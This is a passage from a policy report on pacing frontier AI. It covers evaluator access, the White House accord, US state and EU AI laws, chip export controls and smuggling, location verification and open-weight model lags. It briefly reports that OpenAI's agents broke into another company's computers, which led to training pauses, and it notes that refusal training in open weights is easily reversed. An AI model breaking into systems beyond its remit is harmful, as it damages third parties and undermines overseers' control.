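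Other readers questioned Amodei's commercial interests more than his argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing is dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when guided by a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, noted that some people regarded the essay as marketing for the share offering. He took Amodei's worries at face value but doubted that the plan would happen, because President Donald Trump had rejected a slowdown.

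In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. The METR employees may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval.

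Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praised the commitment but concluded that the companies had not delivered the full access they promised, largely because they wanted to protect trade secrets. Even so, METR's position at Anthropic is a real improvement on a press release. Rivals would find a pause much easier to believe if evaluators could watch it from inside.

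### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official name for AI in general.) The accord is voluntary. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Each company agreed to four layers of protection:

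- controls that monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

None of these layers requires a company to slow down or stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor or single testing method, so six companies could pass six different audits. The evaluators at Anthropic are there because of a promise the company made before it signed the accord. The accord also leaves out the Chinese developers, and any newcomer can decline to join.

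Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories agreed to meet and develop common standards, and they accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law later. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts what Trump called "self-policing" with his June order, which set up a scheme, also voluntary, for the government to examine frontier models before their release. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027.

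### What the laws require

Some laws bind developers whether or not they have signed a pledge. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are narrower and apply mainly to large companies. Both state laws set compute thresholds that only very large training runs reach, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The EU uses a lower threshold for its stricter duties.

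| Law | Developers it covers | Main safety duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
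| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, on similar thresholds | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation. With a fine that small, a company might rationally break the Californian rule to beat its competitors, although it would also risk its reputation and strengthen any lawsuits against it.

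The California and New York laws mostly make a company's own promises legally binding. Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined for failing to follow its published safety framework, but it may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification, so the law would not have prevented a change like Anthropic's in February. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document for these laws, which thezvi took as a sign that companies will write one set of commitments for the regulator and another for themselves.

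The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, and it can require them to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. But a withdrawn model could remain on sale elsewhere, and its developer could keep training a successor in another country. None of the three laws sets a common limit on how fast developers may advance, and a company would need one to slow down without falling behind.

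### Congress after the November elections

A federal law could set such a limit for every developer in the United States. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that such a law had almost no chance of passing before the midterm elections. The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

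The Democrats' majorities fall short of the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026). When the new Congress meets in January 2027, it can hold hearings, demand documents and withhold money from agencies, but any new AI law will probably need Trump's signature.

The main bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No other leading bill comes as close to a compulsory pause. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists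 to protect the public from AI risks.

One obstacle is preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on the original bipartisan plan in June. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act with Republican Jay Obernolte, has been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not yet accepted the changes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah with his own AI safety bill, opposes the three-year override. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel covered by Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

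Giving the government power to stop models also worries people who distrust it. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that an administration could use such a power against companies whose models produce content it dislikes. The libertarian institute would require a precise threshold and a hearing before a judge. It cites a draft bill from Anthropic that defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. A precise threshold would make abuse harder, but it would be difficult to apply before a disaster because tests often cannot establish how dangerous a model is, as Anthropic found with biology.

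In November, Amodei set out his own terms for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and wider control of the pace of progress. He wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. He still thought a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

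### Whether common rules would make stopping cheaper

February's retreat and the summer's pauses seem to point in opposite directions. A sceptic can say that the most safety-minded developer dropped its central promise as soon as keeping it looked like a competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI then halted training of its most valuable models twice in two months and gave up a planned release with no assurance that its rivals would wait, which a simple prisoner's dilemma does not predict.

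The pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than they look, because OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into another company's computers, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and harsher regulation. Much of this harm would have fallen on OpenAI itself, whereas a disaster caused by superintelligence would fall on everyone. The pauses were also short, lasting two weeks and 11 days, or 25 days in total, while the common limit in Gan's illustrative baseline would add 51 months. Amodei's hope for an extra year or two is also far beyond anything a company has yet done alone.

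Anthropic's conditional promise is the best evidence that common rules would help. The company has said it will delay a highly capable model if its competitors show that they are containing the risk, and a law that required all developers to contain it could meet that condition. The law would also remove much of the advantage a rival gains by carrying on while another company pauses. It would need inspectors inside the companies, since a limit that nobody checked would be little better than a promise.

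Without a law, companies would struggle to agree on a limit among themselves. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to train or release models more slowly looks much like an agreement to limit output. Good intentions may not make such a pact legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Each company can still stop on its own, and agreements on testing standards carry less legal risk than agreements on speed.

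Common rules might also protect the companies that are already ahead. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued at the panel Keith covered that differing state requirements burden small businesses most. California's law largely avoids this by reserving its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but that leaves out a well-equipped laboratory that earns little. A speed limit is harder to make neutral. If every company must advance at the same rate, the leader stays in front, and Anthropic would benefit from that more than most. In the race model, a secure lead also lets a developer take more precautions. Lawmakers could let smaller companies advance freely until they reach the frontier, but the leaders would then have more rivals close behind them.

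## US export controls on AI chips

Laws in California, New York and the European Union have little power over a Chinese developer that does no business there. The United States can slow such a developer more directly by denying it chips, and has tried to do so since October 2022.

### Why governments control chips

AI chips are easier to control than research papers and code, which can cross borders in seconds, because someone has to build, ship, install and power them. Ordinary processors are far too slow to replace them. Frontier training runs need so many AI chips that a government can miss a few hundred smuggled ones and still keep a rival from training the largest models.

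Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. The chips also need very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The foreign companies depend on American tools and components, and the United States claims legal authority over many foreign goods made with American technology.

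### Performance limits and chips built to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip above certain performance limits, or the equipment for making such chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower chip-to-chip connections that kept them just under the limits. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules to cover these chips.

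Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS began to require a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks AI. Together they had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and researchers use the "H100-equivalent" as a unit for comparing different chips.)

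American policy then changed direction several times. The Trump administration lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain stronger chips. Nvidia could now apply to sell China the H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. One condition was that a company could ship China no more than half as much of a product as it shipped to users in the United States. By late November, Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 in China.

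In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled some model weights.

These reversals help smugglers. While the H20 restriction was in force, from April to July 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion in AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. The reversals also give Chinese developers reason to invest in domestic chips, since they cannot tell what Washington will let them buy next year.

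### Renting chips abroad and the rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally avoid most of these limits by renting chips abroad. The controls applied to shipping chips, so a data centre in Malaysia could buy thousands of Nvidia's best chips and let a developer in Beijing use them over the internet. According to Epoch AI, this was generally permitted at the time of its study, provided that the customer was not on a sanctions list and the use was not forbidden.

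BIS restricted the practice in a rule that it released on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this threshold equals about 750 H100s.

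That limit is low. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, a typical rate in training, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. BIS counts linked data centres together, but a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected ones. This would work badly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but much better for answering users' questions.

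The rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company needs a licence, even if it bought its chips years ago (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States can receive the chips without a licence, subject to reporting. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence as long as it does not serve Chinese customers above the threshold, while chips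 for a Malaysian competitor require one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations.

China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

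### How smugglers work

Smuggling usually begins with a lawful sale. A shell company in a third country buys servers from a manufacturer or reseller, names itself as the user and sends them on to China. Sometimes the buyer is a working cloud company that keeps some of its chips and passes on the rest. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Dealers inside China also run little risk, because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that America restricts.

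In 2026, American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, in the largest case so far. They allege that the men steered servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which sent most of them to China through brokers. To fool inspectors, the men allegedly filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial numbers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Epoch AI notes that the indictment's only specific figure for servers that reached China is $510 million worth, in April and May 2025.

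Other cases are smaller. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, and Singapore has charged three people over servers worth $390 million. Journalists have reported more smuggling than the courts have established. Gregory Allen, a technology policy researcher, told a House committee in 2025 that The Information had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of more than $100 million in H100 sales. The same outlet later reported that DeepSeek had used thousands of restricted Blackwell chips, which intermediaries had removed from foreign data centres after an inspection and shipped to China. That claim appears in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper by GeoComply, which sells location technology.

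BIS has little money to pursue these networks. According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. BIS's annual budget for enforcing all its export controls was $55 million.

### Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS (2023) expected that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. In a 2025 report, CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated two routes, small orders through shell companies and large orders through cloud companies set up as fronts, drawing random values for the unknown quantities thousands of times.

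Epoch AI estimated the total up to the end of 2025 in two ways. It first added up all the alleged diversions, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, reduced the figure for false or exaggerated reports, and then scaled it up on the assumption that outsiders had detected about a quarter of the smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000. The combined median was 660,000. Epoch AI also compared its results with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology:

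| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS. About 90% of the alleged diversions also come from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. If the missing 50,000 turned out not to have been diverted, the alleged total would fall by about 40%.

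The estimated total depends even more on the detection rate, which Epoch AI thought could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The same known cases imply eight times as many smuggled chips at 10 per cent as at 80 per cent. It is fairly safe to conclude that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but it is unclear whether those chips supplied a fifth of China's AI computing power or more than half.

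### Chips made in China

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them, and American officials have investigated TSMC over its part in producing chips for Huawei. But of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, CNAS found only two that were trained on Chinese chips. Chinese developers mostly preferred Nvidia's hardware for its speed, supply and more mature software.

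The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* tightened American controls on chipmaking equipment in December 2024, but older machines continue to reach China. ASML still expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from Chinese customers, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

### Proving where a chip is

Inspectors cannot visit every data centre, and the Super Micro case suggests that a visit may not be enough. Several researchers propose that the chips themselves help verify where they are. Satellite positioning works poorly for this because data centre walls can block the signal and a smuggler can fake it with equipment costing about $200. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends measuring network delay instead.

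A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, so no other device can answer in its place. The server measures the round-trip time t. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so the chip can be no farther away than

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × t/2.

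Suppose a server in Osaka receives the answer after 9.33 milliseconds. The signal took 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 200,000 km/s × 0.004665 s = 933 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so the chip cannot be there. This delay is typical of traffic between Osaka and Tokyo, which are only about 400 kilometres apart. The 933-kilometre bound is loose because signals take detours and are delayed in network equipment.

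From Shanghai, the typical delay is 24.24 milliseconds each way, which raises the bound to 4,848 kilometres. A circle with that radius around Osaka includes nearly all of China as well as Japan, so the delay does not prove that anyone has smuggled the chip. But if the owner has registered the chip in Tokyo, a delay that long is a good reason to investigate.

Smugglers can easily delay a chip's answer, but that makes the chip look farther away and more suspicious. To make it look closer, they have to speed up the signal. Unused private cable, called dark fibre, removes detours but cannot beat the speed used to calculate the bound. A radio or laser link might. The regulator could allow for this by using the speed of light in a vacuum, but then 4.665 milliseconds would allow for a distance of about 1,400 kilometres, just enough to include Shanghai, and the regulator would need a server closer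 to Tokyo. Attackers could also hack the servers. In one experiment that IAPS cites, controlling a third of them shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 kilometres.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in but not the building, and it does not show what the chip is computing or for whom. The method also fails while chips are in transit or storage, because they can respond only once installed and connected. If a smuggler takes a chip before then and never connects it to the servers, the regulator learns only that it is missing.

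Cost is a minor obstacle to tracking chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software work would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory tracking "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

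On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about a fifth of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers have moved. Nvidia gave no starting date, and TechRadar found no stated penalty for refusing (*Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

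### The bills in the defence package

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. By early December 2026, leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland describes their main provisions:

- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
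- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
- The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, and would extend American controls to their companies if negotiations failed.

None of these had become law by then. Nvidia had lobbied successfully against a related bill in 2025.

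The Chip Security Act may also be weaker than it sounds. The version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to choose a mechanism, and the department could choose periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking. The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheap alternative that would be harder to prepare for, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest American embassy.

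### What the controls have achieved

The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips amount to about a third of China's computing power but only 3 per cent of the world's. This implies that China has roughly 9 per cent of the world's total, not counting what its companies rent abroad. Smugglers can charge a large premium. One order worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, and another worth $180 million sold for $230 million. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.

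Other evidence suggests that the shortage was mild, at least in 2024. Several Chinese start-ups and resellers told reporters that restricted chips were easy to get, and the Financial Times reported in September 2024 that renting Nvidia chips cost less in China than in the United States. China restricted H20 imports in 2025, which also suggests that its government thought the country could manage without them. Most importantly, Chinese developers have continued to release models not far behind the best American ones.

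A developer with too few chips can still put most of them into one good model, but it will run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. Better methods can make up for some of the missing hardware, and Chinese companies could rent or smuggle much of the rest. The controls have not kept China away from the frontier, and the rule on chip rentals is too recent to have changed this. But the small gap between US and Chinese models does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how advanced Chinese models would be without them.

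Even if perfectly enforced, the controls would restrain only some developers. They exist to give the United States an advantage over China, and they set no limit on what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may train. One condition of the January 2026 policy required that sales to China not delay deliveries to American customers. In the race model, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team. Both teams are currently American, so denying chips to Chinese developers does little to reduce the competitive pressure between them. If the controls also make China more determined to win, they increase the enmity that leads teams to cut precautions.

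The better safety argument for export controls is that fewer developers will reach a dangerous level of capability at once, which lowers the combined risk of an accident and leaves more time for an agreement. Avellar and Grunewald hope the tracking methods could later help monitor such an agreement. But China would have to accept the methods too, and it is unlikely to welcome software that Nvidia runs and American officials use for audits.

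## Open-weight releases and falling training costs

Chip controls limit how much computing power a developer can get, but not how efficiently it can use that power. Even where the controls work, more organisations can build a given kind of model over time, because training gets cheaper every year and latecomers can learn from existing models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without training it themselves.

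### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since the start of the year. It used an index that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The time between those two dates was the lag for that day.

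The "not significantly better" standard is generous to open-weight models, because the researchers redrew the test results at random many times and counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the redraws. If they had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. They also gave two reasons why the true gap may be larger: the leading companies do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones.

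The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which require more than ten years of cybersecurity experience. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

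AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released, so AISI's overall range of four to seven months understates V4-Pro's lag. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, which makes it an easier target than a well-run company's network.

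AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap was narrowing. Later evidence is less clear. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3's lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, on a different set of tests. The lag also depends on how recently the leading developers have made a large advance. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had seen. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot was about to release openly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was still significantly weaker than the newest closed models.

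All of these lags are short compared with how long lawmaking takes. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year just to choose a way to track chips.

### Why nobody can recall a release

A company that sells access to a closed model runs it on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse, screen requests, ban customers, fix weak safeguards and, if necessary, withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can copy them, share them and run them on private machines without monitoring. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". The European Commission can order a model off the European market, but the order would not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

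Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. But those refusals depend on the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them with further training. AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse this way, and refusals barely slowed its researchers down in its tests. A developer that discovers the problem later can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Anyone who steals a closed model's weights escapes its owner's controls in the same way.

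Hardware is only a short-lived barrier to running a strong model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer's model gains some of the ability that its rival paid for in experiments and training runs.

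Distilling a large model into a smaller one preserves narrow skills much better than broad knowledge. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for DeepSeek's R1 and several smaller models distilled from it. On a set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97 per cent, a version with 32 billion weights scored 94 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 84 per cent. On graduate-level science questions, the same three models scored 72, 62 and 34 per cent.

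Distillation therefore saves a lot of computation for a developer that wants one skill, and less for one that wants a general model. Epoch AI's rough guess is that it cuts the computation needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. That would not close the gap in resources, since Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other work. To reason well in many settings, a model usually also needs its own large-scale training by trial and error.

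In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can hardly check its accusation without its records of who used Claude. American companies now want Washington to regulate Chinese distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). A company could also protect itself by selling its best models only to selected customers, but it would lose much of its revenue.

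Distillation weakens Yudkowsky's argument that if a leader stops, others overtake it. Followers who rely on copying could soon reach the level at which the leader stopped, but to go further they would have to do the research themselves. Having a tenth of the leader's computing power would hinder them most at that point, because AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. A leader's pause would therefore probably slow its imitators too, though not immediately.

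### How fast training gets cheaper

Each year, more efficient algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Researchers' estimates of the annual reduction range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of 60.

The best-known figure, about 3 times a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out gains from better methods in later stages. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures: a guess of about 4 by Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 by Gundlach and colleagues, who studied open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. A December 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, which compares models by benchmark scores, gives about 6.

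MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead measures how quickly the computation later developers need to match an existing level of capability falls. For each level on a capability index, it estimates a yearly rate by fitting a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

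Those two figures rest on few models. Rates for single levels ran from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and the highest was based on less than seven months of data. The results also depend on who reached a level first. If the first developer used a lot of computation to make up for poor methods, the next one looks extraordinarily efficient. Leaving out Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, which have that reputation, lowers the 60 to 44 but does not change the 16. Overall, the author expected 20 times for the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

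Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates include different things. Distillation helps developers catch up faster but doesn't help the leader, which has no stronger model to copy. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which saves training computation but makes them more expensive to use. Epoch AI adds that better data may account for most of the progress that people attribute to algorithms, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate almost tenfold.

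The estimate of 3 times a year is probably too low for a developer trying to catch up today, because it leaves out later-stage training and distillation, which are two of the main ways to catch up. The estimate of 60 is too fragile to plan around. About 10 times a year is a reasonable working figure, though it is not a measurement.

Individual models show the same trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. It also estimates that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth as much, to train V3, which was released in December 2024 and scores higher on Epoch AI's index. Training compute therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year between the two models, and the true rate must be higher because V3 is the better model.

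### What happens to a compute threshold

If efficiency grows r times a year, a capability that needs an amount of computation C today will need C/r^t after t years. The requirement falls tenfold in 1/log₁₀(r) years. For a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP now, the estimates imply the following:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
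| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^21 |

At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s need about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations. That is roughly the amount of computing power that a Chinese company may still rent from a foreign data centre without an American licence. They could perform 10^24 operations in under six weeks. After two years at the fastest rate in the table, a single H100 could do the whole job in about three months, and no export control can track single chips.

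The fastest rate is unlikely to last that long for one fixed capability. Epoch AI's newsletter on distillation expresses doubt that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Each task must also require some minimum amount of computation, though nobody knows how close today's methods are to it.

A law with a fixed threshold therefore covers less and less of what worried the legislators who wrote it. GPT-4 is above the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's stricter duties begin. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores far higher than GPT-4 but is below that threshold, at an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission can also impose the duties on a model below the threshold. Lowering the threshold every year would gradually extend the law to universities and small companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous. The limits in a treaty would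 have the same problem.

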